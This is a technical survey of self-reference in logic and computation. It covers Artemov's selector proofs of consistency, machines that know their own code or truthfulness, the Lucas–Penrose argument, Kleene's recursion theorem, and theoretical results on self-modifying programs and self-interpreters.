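Each step is mechanical, and PA can prove that the procedure always produces a correct proof. Writing s for the selector, PA proves:

*For every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".*

Con(PA) is the simpler sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Deriving it from the result above would require inferring within PA that these formulas are all true because they are all provable. PA has no general principle that allows this inference, and Artemov accepts that Con(PA) remains unprovable in PA.

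PA can make the inference for any particular number. For 2430, it can calculate s(2430) and confirm that this number codes a proof of "2430 does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The coded proof can then be written out in PA. This works because, as Gödel noticed in 1938, PA proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A" for each particular number m and sentence A. If m codes a proof of A, PA proves A, and otherwise PA refutes the "if" part by calculation. Selector proofs therefore give PA no new theorems.

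### A selector that proves too little

Artemov himself describes a much simpler selector that passes the same formal test. Given a number n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation as a proof that n does not code one. If n does code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector extends that proof to derive the same statement, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this procedure always works too, but that is no evidence that PA is consistent.

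Artemov answers that this selector proves the schema but not consistency, because it would return a "fake proof" if given a real contradiction. He requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the given derivation contains no contradiction. His claim therefore depends mainly on an informal requirement.

The formal result cannot support that conclusion, because any selector that always works, including Artemov's, would also "prove" that a real contradiction did not exist. If D contained a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be part of C, step 3 would use D to prove C, and the remaining steps would work as before. Artemov notes that his construction also works for extensions of PA in the same language. One such extension adds 0 = 1 as an axiom. Given the one-line derivation "0 = 1", the selector for this theory produces a proof, within the theory, that the derivation does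 not contain 0 = 1. PA can verify that this selector always works, even though the theory is inconsistent.

Artemov (2026) replies in *Provability of Consistency* that the informal argument is an essential part of any consistency proof and would fail for an inconsistent theory. On his account, formalising the argument in PA shows only that it uses no assumptions beyond PA's axioms. He adds that the standard reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, because PA proves the consistency statement based on Rosser's predicate, and logicians reject that statement as a way of expressing consistency on informal grounds.

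He is right that both sides rely on judgement. But the objection that Rosser's statement could be true even if PA were inconsistent applies equally to the sentence PA proves about Artemov's selector. Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that EA can prove a sentence of this kind, so we can establish it without assuming that PA is consistent. Con(PA), by contrast, is true on the standard interpretation exactly when PA is consistent.

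Artemov objects to Con(PA) because its "for every x" also covers non-standard numbers in some models of PA, and these do not code real proofs. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he argues that the schema captures consistency and that Con(PA) is a stronger claim. Adding the whole schema to PA gives no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) does. But when he formalises "every formula in the schema is true" within PA, PA proves the resulting sentence equivalent to Con(PA). The difference is between a list of formulas and the claim that all of them are true, and anyone who calls PA consistent is making that claim.

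### What selector proofs can reach

Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of a theory W's consistency schema exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition is based on an earlier result of Aleksandar Ignjatović.

One direction generalises the simple selector. Suppose PA proves the conditional that if PA is consistent, then W is consistent. If a number n does not code a contradiction in W, a calculation proves that it does not. If n does code one, then W is inconsistent, so by the conditional PA is inconsistent too and proves every formula, including the one we need. In the other direction, suppose PA proves that every formula in W's schema is provable in PA. If one of these formulas were false, a calculation would refute it, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, all the formulas are true and W is consistent.

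When W is PA, the condition is that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is a tautology. The existence of a selector proof for PA therefore gives no formal evidence about whether PA is consistent. Gadsby leaves open whether Artemov's informal argument adds any, and notes that the selectors from this general theorem do not meet Artemov's informal requirement.

The condition also limits the method. In 2019 Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently told Artemov that PA cannot certify PA plus Con(PA) in this way. If it could, PA would prove "if PA is consistent, then PA plus Con(PA) is consistent". PA plus Con(PA) proves the "if" part, so it would also prove its own consistency sentence, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA therefore cannot certify any theory that contains PA plus Con(PA).

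PA can certify some theories stronger than itself. One adds the "slow consistency" of PA, the statement that the nth in a sequence of larger and larger parts of PA is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. The function has a value at every n, but PA cannot prove this, so slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA), though PA still cannot prove it. Gadsby reports that Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to prove that if PA is consistent, it remains so when such principles are added. Selector proofs are useful for comparing theories in this way, whether or not they count as proofs of self-consistency.

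Selector proofs also have uses outside consistency. Goodstein sequences are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously before falling to 0. PA does not prove that they all reach 0, but it has a selector proof for the list of claims that the sequence starting from 0 does, the sequence starting from 1 does, and so on. The simple trick would not work here, because PA can't prove in advance that every calculation will end.

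### Compact proofs and set theory

A selector proof is compact if PA can prove that all the selected proofs use axioms from a single finite part of PA. Gadsby shows that a list F(0), F(1), F(2), ... has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves "for every x, F(x)". This is because, for any given finite part of PA and any given formula F, PA can prove that F(x) is true for every number x for which that part proves F(x).

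Lev Beklemishev asked which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, answers that it rules out compact ones. Artemov's own proof is non-compact because derivations with more complex formulas require a higher Trₙ and therefore more of PA's induction axioms.

However, a selector can be non-compact without being informative. The simple selector must be non-compact too, or PA would prove Con(PA). Yet if PA is consistent, every proof this selector produces is a calculation that can be done in Q. It is non-compact only because PA cannot rule out that the selector will encounter a contradiction. Gadsby proves that adding a second layer, with a selector that produces proofs about another selector, makes nothing new provable.

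*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends Artemov's construction to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and other theories that can prove the consistency of their finite parts by a uniform method. Grobner's selector takes a derivation, identifies the finitely many axioms it uses, and proves that those axioms are consistent and that the derivation therefore does not end in 0 = 1.

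Grobner separates this from the simple kind of selector he calls "scheme-level". He traces the idea behind the simple kind to Pudlák, who showed in 1986 that PA and ZF can prove "there is no proof of a contradiction of length at most m" by proofs whose length grows only polynomially with m. Grobner's own definition requires a selector to go through the consistency of the axioms actually used. This turns much of Artemov's informal requirement into a rule about how to construct the proof, but it does not exclude inconsistent theories. An inconsistent extension of PA proves everything, including the consistency of each of its finite parts, and Grobner's theorem applies to it.

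His conclusions are more cautious than Artemov's. He holds that selector proofs do not challenge Gödel's theorem, and that they give neither Con(T) nor a general principle for passing from "A is provable" to A. They show that a single procedure can supply a separate consistency proof for each derivation, even though the theory cannot combine those proofs into one sentence. Willard had read Artemov's earlier work similarly, as an infinite series of theorems in place of the one unifying theorem that Hilbert wanted.

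### Ford's change of logic

Classical logic assumes that every sentence is true or false. *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) drops this assumption. Its system allows a sentence L to be defined as "not L". To avoid a contradiction, the system adds a premise to some rules of inference, in effect requiring a proof that the sentence in question has a truth value. L has no such proof, so those rules don't apply to it.

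In the arithmetic of Ford (2026), *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, a sentence "for every x, A(x)" counts as true if the system's own proof search establishes A(x) for an unspecified x, false if the search refutes A for a particular number, and neither otherwise. Unlike Willard's theories, this system proves that addition and multiplication are total. It also has a formula for truth in its entire language, according to Ford (2026), *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, while PA has only partial truth definitions.

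Ford's system lacks some ordinary reasoning. "A or not A" can fail for sentences with quantifiers, and deriving B from the assumption A does not always justify "if A then B", because A may have no truth value. For some lists of formulas, the system still proves each formula but not the corresponding universal sentence. Its consistency was proved from outside the system, in Isabelle/HOL.

Artemov reports that a later paper by Ford adds a rule that lets the system derive a single universal consistency sentence. The rule makes the system strictly stronger, whereas selector proofs leave PA's theorems unchanged. Ford's sentence is not directly comparable to Con(PA), because a universal sentence in Ford's system is true only if the proof search establishes it, while Con(PA) is true if no number codes a contradiction, whether or not anyone can prove it.

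### Self-verifying AI

Artemov claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and that it undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds can do what no machine can. Willard expected AI systems to work better if they had some knowledge of their own consistency.

Suppose an AI system reasons in PA and has found a proof. It can use Artemov's certificate to prove that this proof does not end in 0 = 1, but it could also establish this by reading the last line. It cannot use the certificate to conclude that it will never find a contradiction, since that is Con(PA).

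It also does not allow the system to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. Before letting another program act on any theorem that program proves in PA, the system would need some assurance that all such theorems are true. Once the system has a particular proof, it can check the proof and accept the conclusion, but PA already allowed this.

The certificate would not reassure an outside observer either, because an inconsistent system could produce one of the same form. Artemov concedes that the value of a selector proof depends on how much we already trust the theory. Its advantage, in his view, is that someone who accepts PA's axioms can use them to argue that any given derivation is consistent, without having to trust a stronger theory. This gain is modest, and it does not remove Gödel's barrier to a general guarantee.

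Willard's theories come closer to a general guarantee, because they prove a single sentence that covers all their future tableau proofs. But a system built on one of these theories could not extend this guarantee to proofs that use arbitrary lemmas, which mathematicians and most proof-checking programs rely on. Its designers would also have to justify the self-consistency axiom themselves before adding it.

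## Machines that know their own code or their own truthfulness

Peano arithmetic (PA) can describe itself but has no word for "I". Several logicians have added a first-person operator, K, which means "I know that". A machine using this language can know which program it is, or it can know that everything it knows is true, but a machine that knew both would contradict itself.

### Epistemic arithmetic

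In this literature a machine is a program that prints sentences one after another, and it "knows" a sentence if it eventually prints it. Knowing in this sense does not require consciousness. John Myhill proposed an arithmetic of knowledge in 1960, and William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed the version called epistemic arithmetic in the 1980s. It adds K to the language of PA and extends induction to formulas that contain K. It also has four laws of knowledge, for all formulas A and B:

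- KA, whenever A is a truth of logic.
- K(A → B) → (KA → KB). I know whatever follows directly from things I know.
- KA → A. Whatever I know is true. This law is called factivity.
- KA → KKA. If I know A, I know that I know it.

For each axiom A, KA is also an axiom. The system therefore contains K(KA → A), which means the knower knows that what it knows is true.

These laws describe an idealised knower. Nobody could know every truth of logic, because most of them contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*).

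K applies directly to a formula, as "not" does, rather than to the formula's code. If K were a predicate of codes, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and the laws above would lead to the same contradiction as in Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge. Treating K as an operator avoids this as long as nothing else connects K with codes, but a machine that knows its own program has such a connection.

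### Why a machine cannot know both

Suppose we number all programs. A machine knows its exact code if there is a particular number e such that, for every sentence A, it knows "I know A if and only if program e prints the code of A". Reinhardt proved that no machine can know this and also satisfy all the laws of epistemic arithmetic. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof:

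1. k ↔ program e never prints the code of k. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence k.
2. Kk ↔ program e prints the code of k. The machine knows this about its own code.
3. Kk ↔ ¬k. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. Kk → k. This is factivity.
5. k. If k were false, line 3 would give Kk, and line 4 would then give k.
6. Kk. The machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, so it also knows line 5, which follows from them.
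7. ¬k. This follows from lines 3 and 6, and it contradicts line 5.

Only line 6 requires the machine to know that its knowledge is true, and only for the sentence k. If the machine's knowledge is true but the machine does not know this, the reasoning ends at line 5, and k is true without the machine ever knowing it. The proof does not use the law KA → KKA.

### Truthfulness without the exact code

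A machine can know that its knowledge is true if it does not have to know anything about its program. Alexander's proof starts with axioms that include PA, factivity and the other laws of knowledge except KA → KKA. He counts KA as true when A is true and follows from these axioms. This definition is not circular, because A is shorter than KA and we can settle its truth first.

Factivity now holds by definition, and the other axioms are easy to verify. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so the condition that A be true makes no difference. The machine knows exactly the statements that follow from the axioms, and a program can list them. Since factivity is one of the axioms, the machine knows it.

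Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it is a machine. It would know that some program prints exactly what it knows, but it would not know this of any particular program. Similarly, someone can know that one of the keys on a ring opens a door without knowing which one. In symbols, the two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of K and "there is an e". Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

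The short proof above becomes circular if we add "I am a machine" to the axioms. That axiom is true only if a program can list the machine's knowledge, but the proof establishes this only after showing that all the axioms are true. Carlson avoided the circularity by dividing knowledge into stages. He numbered the stages with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, … to ω, ω + 1, and so on. K now carries a stage label α and means "I know by stage α that". A sentence about what the machine knows by one stage can become known only at a later stage, so we can show that the axioms are true stage by stage.

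We then have to remove the labels. Any proof mentions only finitely many stages, and Carlson's theory of ordinals shows that at certain points we can replace the later stages in a proof with earlier ones arranged in the same pattern. Axioms past those points therefore prove nothing new about earlier stages, and we can erase the labels.

In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2015) proves a weaker version using elementary methods and a shorter series of ordinals. His machine still knows that it is truthful and that it has some code. But it does not need to satisfy KA → KKA, and it knows only in certain cases that its knowledge is closed under inference.

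### The exact code without truthfulness

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, keeps the exact code and gives up knowledge of factivity. The construction has four steps:

1. For each number n, write down a theory Σ(n). It contains PA and all the laws of knowledge except factivity. For every sentence A, it also has the axiom "KA if and only if program n prints the code of A", with similar axioms for formulas that have a variable. Finally, for each axiom A of the theory, KA is an axiom as well.
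2. Write a program that takes any n and produces a program listing everything that follows from Σ(n). Call the number of the resulting program f(n).
3. Apply Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that for any such computable f there is an n for which programs n and f(n) print the same things. For this n, program n prints exactly the consequences of Σ(n), the theory whose axioms describe what program n prints.
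4. Let the machine know exactly these consequences, and check that the axioms are true. The axioms about program n are true because of the choice of n. If the machine knows A, it also knows KA, because Σ(n) contains KB for each axiom B used to derive A, along with the laws needed to repeat the derivation inside K.

All the axioms are true, so everything the machine knows is true. This property, factivity, is not among the axioms, and by Reinhardt's theorem the machine cannot know that it holds.

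Löb's theorem limits what such a machine can know about its own truthfulness. Because the machine knows its code, it can express its knowledge with an arithmetical predicate, and it knows laws that match the three derivability conditions. It therefore knows "if I know P, then P" only for sentences P that it already knows. In particular, it does not know that it will never print 0 = 1.

The same is true of PA if we read K as "provable in PA", but then the code is part of K's definition. For Alexander's machine, K is an undefined term, so the axioms linking K to program n add new information, like the discovery that the man in aisle five is oneself.

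*Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, by Aldini, Fano and Graziani, describes a special case in which a machine knows both its code and its factivity. Let A(x) be "program x outputs 1 when run on its own number x", and let KA(x) be "I know A(x)". If the machine knows its code, there is a program e of which it knows "KA(x) if and only if program e accepts x". Let x be e. If a program accepts an input by outputting 1, then "program e accepts e" is A(e). The machine therefore knows that KA(e) and A(e) are equivalent, so it knows KA(e) → A(e).

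Aldini and colleagues suggest that a machine that knows which universal program it is thereby knows its own factivity, meaning that whatever it knows is true. Their example establishes this for only one sentence, the Henkin sentence A(e), which is equivalent to the statement that the machine knows A(e). By Löb's theorem the machine knows A(e), so any other sentence it knows would be an equally good example. The special case is therefore not an exception to Reinhardt's theorem.

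*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) gives a more general repair. It divides axioms into global ones, which the agent knows, and local ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. We may infer KA from A only if the proof of A used no local axioms. Solovay's logic G* fits this pattern, with the axioms of GL as global and □p → p as local. If factivity is local, K can even be a predicate of codes, and Alexander proves that the resulting system is consistent with PA. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" then causes no contradiction, because its proof uses factivity and so we cannot infer that the agent knows it.

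| Machine | Knows it has some code | Knows its exact code | Knows its knowledge is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson's | yes | no | yes |
| Alexander's (2013) | yes | yes | no |
| Ruled out by Reinhardt | yes | yes | yes |

Carlson's machine and Alexander's each know something about themselves that the other cannot learn without losing some of its own self-knowledge. Self-knowledge therefore has parts that trade off against each other, which counts against treating it as a single quantity that systems have more or less of, or as a single property that a system either has or lacks.

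### Machines that know about one another

Several machines can divide knowledge of their codes and truthfulness among themselves. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, considers infinite families of theories, each arranged in an order with no infinite descending chain. In one family, every theory contains statements that give the exact code of every theory, including itself, and affirm the truth of all the theories below it. In another, the statements in each theory affirm its own truth and the truth of those below it, but give exact codes only for those below it. They also affirm that every theory in the family has some code.

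The first of these families comes from the same use of Kleene's theorem, with one program listing the consequences of all the theories. Alexander then proves the theories true, working up from the bottom of the order. Whenever a theory states that another is true, the other is lower in the order, so Alexander has already proved it true.

If the order has an infinite descending chain, neither kind of family is possible for theories that contain some basic facts about ordinals. Without those facts, some such orders allow these families, although Alexander's proof does not construct one.

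The ordinals matter because a machine that knows another's code and truthfulness can always name a larger ordinal. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. If a program prints something, and everything it prints is a program that names an ordinal, then it names the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. A program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end names ω.

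Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B's knowledge is true. From the code, A can work out a program that prints every program B knows to name an ordinal. A knows that the printed programs do name ordinals, because it knows that B's knowledge is true. The program that prints them therefore also names an ordinal, larger than any B can name, and A knows this too.

So there can be no infinite sequence of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because their ordinals would have to decrease forever. A machine that knew both things about itself would form such a sequence when repeated forever, so Reinhardt's conclusion follows again for machines with this basic knowledge of ordinals. This proof does not use the diagonal lemma, and its language lacks even symbols for addition and multiplication, so the conflict is not just a side effect of self-referential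 sentences.

Alexander measures a machine's intelligence by the largest ordinals it can name, and he takes the result as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer would presumably know the code and truthfulness of the machine it designs, so it would always rank above that machine. He allows an exception when two designers each keep part of the code secret from the other.

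A single designer can also escape this conclusion. A machine that reasons in PA can write a program that lists the theorems of set theory, which proves the existence of far larger ordinals than PA does. The machine knows the program's code but does not know that all the theorems are true. A designer can therefore build a program stronger than itself, but the result limits which programs it can certify as truthful. The same demand for certainty creates the Löbian obstacle for agents that must trust their successors.

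### The Lucas–Penrose argument

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel cautiously concluded from his theorems that either no machine can produce all the mathematics that an idealised human mind can, or there are mathematical truths that such a mind can never prove. If everything the mind proves is true and a machine produces exactly the mind's theorems, then some true sentence is missing from the machine's list, so the mind can't prove it either. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino show in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* that the missing truths would include Π₁ sentences, the same kind as Con(PA).

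Gödel believed that minds surpass machines, but he did not think he had proved it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 to have proved it, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* gives its basic form. Suppose that a machine lists all the mathematics I accept. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that does not follow from anything on the list. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so I accept G, and it must be on the list after all.

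Hilary Putnam answered an earlier version of this argument in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To prove G itself, a person would have to prove that the machine is consistent, which they are unlikely to manage for a program complicated enough to produce all their mathematics. Koellner explains that Gödel had made much the same point. Gödel held that if we know a formal system to be correct, we know something it cannot prove, but he allowed that some system might produce all our mathematics without our ever being able to know, with mathematical certainty, that it was correct.

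Lucas could reply that he doesn't need to inspect the program, because knowledge is always true and therefore consistent, so a program that produces his knowledge must be consistent too. Paul Benacerraf's 1967 answer applies here. I could still be a machine, and the argument shows at most that I could not then know which one.

Carlson's theorem makes Benacerraf's answer precise by showing that a machine can be in this position. Carlson's machine knows that its knowledge is true, so it also knows "I will never know that 0 = 1". This single sentence covers everything the machine will ever know, which is more than Artemov's selector proofs provide. The second incompleteness theorem still prevents the machine from proving the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms. The machine cannot derive the arithmetical sentence from the one it knows because it does not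 know which axioms are its own.

A machine can therefore be sure of its own consistency, so being sure of one's own consistency does not show that human minds surpass machines. The machine has this assurance because factivity is one of its axioms. People also accept factivity as part of what "know" means, and Lucas's argument uses nothing more than that, so one cannot defend the argument by objecting that only people understand why knowledge must be true.

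Koellner concludes more generally that Lucas and Penrose, or anyone else, would need a further assumption to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. He grants them all the laws of epistemic arithmetic and standard axioms for arithmetical truth. These are enough to prove Gödel's "either … or" conclusion, but results of Reinhardt and Carlson show that they cannot prove the stronger claim. Koellner deals with Penrose's 1994 argument separately because it needs a concept of truth that also applies to sentences about truth.

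Schwarz doubts that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. If knowledge (K) is a predicate of codes, "I do not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction even for a person who is not a machine, so Lucas cannot blame a similar contradiction on mechanism. Treating K as an operator avoids the paradox, but Lucas then has to explain how the mind connects its own knowledge with the codes a program prints.

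If I wanted to know whether a program said to produce my mathematics prints only truths, I could examine the program, which Putnam thought too difficult. Or I could recognise the program as my own and rely on the fact that my knowledge is true. Carlson's machine cannot use this second method because it does not know which program it is, and Alexander's cannot because it does not know that its knowledge is true. Nobody has shown that humans are in a better position than these machines.

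## Programs that contain, run or check their own description

Alexander's machine that knows its own code relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that programs in any ordinary programming language can use their own source code. However, having the code does not let a program work out everything about its own behaviour, and proof checkers that verify their own code still rely on something unverified.

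### Kleene's recursion theorem

Number all programs, and let f be a computable function that turns the number of any program into the number of another. Kleene's theorem states that for some e, programs e and f(e) do the same thing on every input. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives a short proof:

1. For each number x, write a program that takes an input z and first runs program x on the number x. If that yields a number v, it then runs program v on z. Call the number of this new program q(x). A machine can compute q(x) without running anything, because it only has to write the program down.
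2. Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x. It always stops, because f and q always give a result.
3. Let e be q(b). By step 1, program e first runs program b on the number b, which yields f(q(b)), or f(e). It then runs program f(e) on z.

Running a program on its own number plays the same role here as substituting a formula's own code into the formula in the diagonal lemma. The theorem guarantees only that programs n and f(n) behave alike, so their texts may differ. For example, if f(n) = n + 1, no n equals f(n), but there are still two programs with consecutive numbers that behave alike.

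To get a program that prints its own number, let f(n) be a program that prints n. Program e then prints e, because it does what f(e) does. The theorem also gives programs that call themselves. Let f(x) be a program that returns 1 if its input n is 0, and otherwise runs program x on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. Program e then computes 1 × 2 × … × n by running itself on smaller numbers. Turing machines have no instruction for self-calls, but *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene's theorem makes them possible.

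In *Löb's Theorem* (2016), Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein describe three ways for a Python program to print its own source code. The empty program does so by printing nothing. Another program opens the file that contains it and prints the contents, so it depends on Python to supply the source. A third program builds its own text:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked `%s`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. `repr` adds the quotation marks, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` becomes a single `%`. The program contains a description of most of itself and a rule for filling in the rest. It does not contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever. *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates a similar idea with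 a robot that has a transparent front. The robot looks in a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so there is no infinite regress.

The proof of Kleene's recursion theorem needs a language in which we can write an interpreter, a program that runs any program whose number it receives. We must also be able to compute the number of a new program made by building given data into an existing one. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) notes that the theorem fails for some unusual ways of numbering programs. But general-purpose languages meet both conditions, so their programs can use their own source code even if the language has no special feature for this. Similarly, Peano arithmetic can represent itself because it can represent formal systems in general.

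The theorem also has practical uses. Suppose two programs must each confirm that the other is running the right code. If each has to contain a fingerprint of the other's code, we cannot finish either one first. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) addresses this problem with a version of the theorem that covers several programs at once. The proof of that version is the basis for software that rewrites the programs.

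### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced descendants more complex than they are. He imagined a machine floating among many spare parts, with a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. The machine's own tape describes all three.

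The controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. It then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The tape therefore serves both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. The template in the Python program has the same two uses, because the program both fills in the template's gap and quotes the template.

If the tape also describes another device, the offspring will have that device too. A random change to this part of the tape passes to later generations, so some descendants may be more capable than their ancestors. Damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller can leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

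Von Neumann concluded that machines below a "critical size" of complication can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make equally or more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote his account in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and note that he connected this threshold with self-reproduction but never defined complication precisely.

Self-reproduction alone can't be the threshold, because even a two-line program can print itself. Later researchers also designed self-copying patterns much simpler than von Neumann's machine by giving up its ability to build anything a tape describes. That ability lets his machine pass on arbitrary changes. His argument is therefore better evidence for a threshold in the range of things a machine can build than for one in its size.

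### A threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues propose that a self-improving AI system crosses a similar threshold when it can simulate its own operation and use the results to change itself. They call this introspection, but a program needs only its own source code to do it, so "self-simulation" is a clearer name.

They obtain such a program from Kleene's theorem by building f from three parts. A simulator runs a given program for at most T steps, an evaluator scores the record of that run, and a modifier writes a new program based on the score and the old source code. The theorem then gives a program that applies these three parts to its own source code and outputs a successor. Without the limit T, the simulator might never stop and the theorem would not apply.

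The limit also restricts how much of its own run the program can predict. Simulating T steps one by one takes at least T steps, so the program's own run lasts longer than the part it simulates. The simulation always ends before the simulated program has evaluated itself.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on complete self-modification concerns programs with a fixed layout, consisting of a body, which does the program's work, and a description of the body, from which the program can reconstruct its full source. They assume that this reconstruction is exact, that a program can compute where each of its parts begins and ends, and that each successor runs in turn. They claim that a finite chain of successors leads from any such program to any source code.

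In one proof, a program goes through every possible string of stored data until it reaches the desired code, then outputs that code. A program can also replace the part of itself that makes changes by storing the new version as data, passing control to it, and then overwriting the old version.

The theorem as stated is false for some of these programs. Each program is defined to produce its successor using the modifier it already contains, so a program whose modifier changes nothing only ever outputs itself. The proof works only if we can choose a new modifier whenever we need one. But then the result is almost trivial, because we can choose a modifier that outputs whatever code we want in one step, without using the program's self-description.

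Putting a safety rule in a self-modifying program's source code doesn't by itself protect the rule. Zhang and colleagues go further and infer that no such rule is guaranteed to survive, and that only a boundary outside the program can protect it. This is too strong, because if the code that makes the modifications never changes the rule or itself, both survive in every successor.

Another of their theorems is that complete self-modification requires a self-description. They assume that the system receives none of its source code from outside and computes each change itself from the data it has. Suppose such a system can write any content into any part of its code while leaving the rest alone. It can then make the empty change, which they argue means outputting its complete source. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as a part, so the system must store a description and expand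 it.

This argument assumes that a system changes itself by writing out its whole source again. A program that can overwrite single cells of its own memory can leave itself unchanged by doing nothing, and it can alter any cell without a description of the others. The theorem therefore applies to systems that build complete successors, as von Neumann's machine does, but not to every system that can modify itself.

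Their last main result is that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance, as long as some programs meet it and others do not. They derive this from Rice's theorem, which covers every such question about a program's behaviour. Kleene's theorem gives a direct proof. Suppose an algorithm could decide the question, and take one good program that meets the standard and one bad program that doesn't. Let f(x) be the bad program if the algorithm accepts program x, and the good program if it rejects x. By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves like f(e). If the algorithm accepts e, then e behaves like the bad program, and if it rejects e, then e behaves like the good one, so the algorithm is wrong about e in both cases.

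The limit applies equally to an outside algorithm that judges other programs, so it isn't specific to self-knowledge. An evaluator can still always determine what a program does in its first T steps, and in particular cases it may be able to prove that a change is an improvement. An agent that changes itself only after finding such a proof is a Gödel machine, and Zhang and colleagues show how to build one within their framework.

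Kleene's theorem guarantees that general-purpose languages contain self-simulating programs, so writing one is not the main difficulty. But the threshold remains a conjecture, because none of these theorems shows that a chain of successors will keep getting better once it starts, or that it must get worse without self-simulation.

### Languages in which every program stops

Some programming languages guarantee that every program stops. Kleene's theorem fails in any such language whose programs can add 1. Let f turn each program into one whose result is larger by 1. A program that always stops can't behave like the program f makes from it, because their results differ. In a general-purpose language, the program that Kleene's theorem supplies for this f runs forever.

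For the same reason, researchers long believed that such a language could not have a self-interpreter, a program in the language that runs any other program in it. Ding and Zhang (2024) set out the argument in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*. Suppose u(c, x) gives the result of running the program with code c on input x. Then p(x) = u(x, x) + 1 is also a program in the language. If its code is c, then p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible.

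Gross and colleagues connect this with Löb's theorem. Many languages give each program a type, such as "takes a number and returns a number". In a language where every program stops, we can read each type as a proposition and each program of that type as a proof of it. A program that takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B then proves "if A then B". The empty type, which has no programs, stands for a false proposition.

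Let □X be the type of codes for programs of type X. An interpreter takes such a code and returns the program's result, so its type is □X → X, which corresponds to the logical statement "if X is provable then X". Where Löb's theorem holds, an interpreter for the empty type would yield a program of the empty type, making the language inconsistent. A consistent language of this kind therefore cannot have a single interpreter for all types. *Löb's Theorem* includes a proof of this result for a small language, checked in Agda.

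In *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*, Kavvos reads Löb's theorem constructively as a form of recursion. Given a program f that turns codes for type X into results of type X, the theorem supplies a program g that applies f to g's own code. If f is an interpreter, g only runs itself, so it never stops.

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, nevertheless built a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a typed language in which every program stops. The type of a program's code depends on the type of the program. The usual contradiction uses u(x, x), where x is both the code of a program and that program's input. F-omega's type rules don't guarantee that this double use is allowed, so the contradiction does not arise.

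The self-interpreter doesn't contradict Löb's theorem either. *Löb's Theorem* reports, from conversations with Matt Brown, that the F-omega codes have no separate syntax for types. The language has codes for programs but not for the propositions they prove, so we cannot state Löb's theorem for it in the usual form.

A self-interpreter recovers a program from its code. The coding has to meet only two conditions: different programs get different codes, and a code contains no unfinished computation. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that these conditions are so weak that practically any language with numbers and pairs meets them, even if all its programs stop. Bauer admits that his own example abuses the definition. He writes that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a better structure, but that nobody had yet defined exactly what makes it better.

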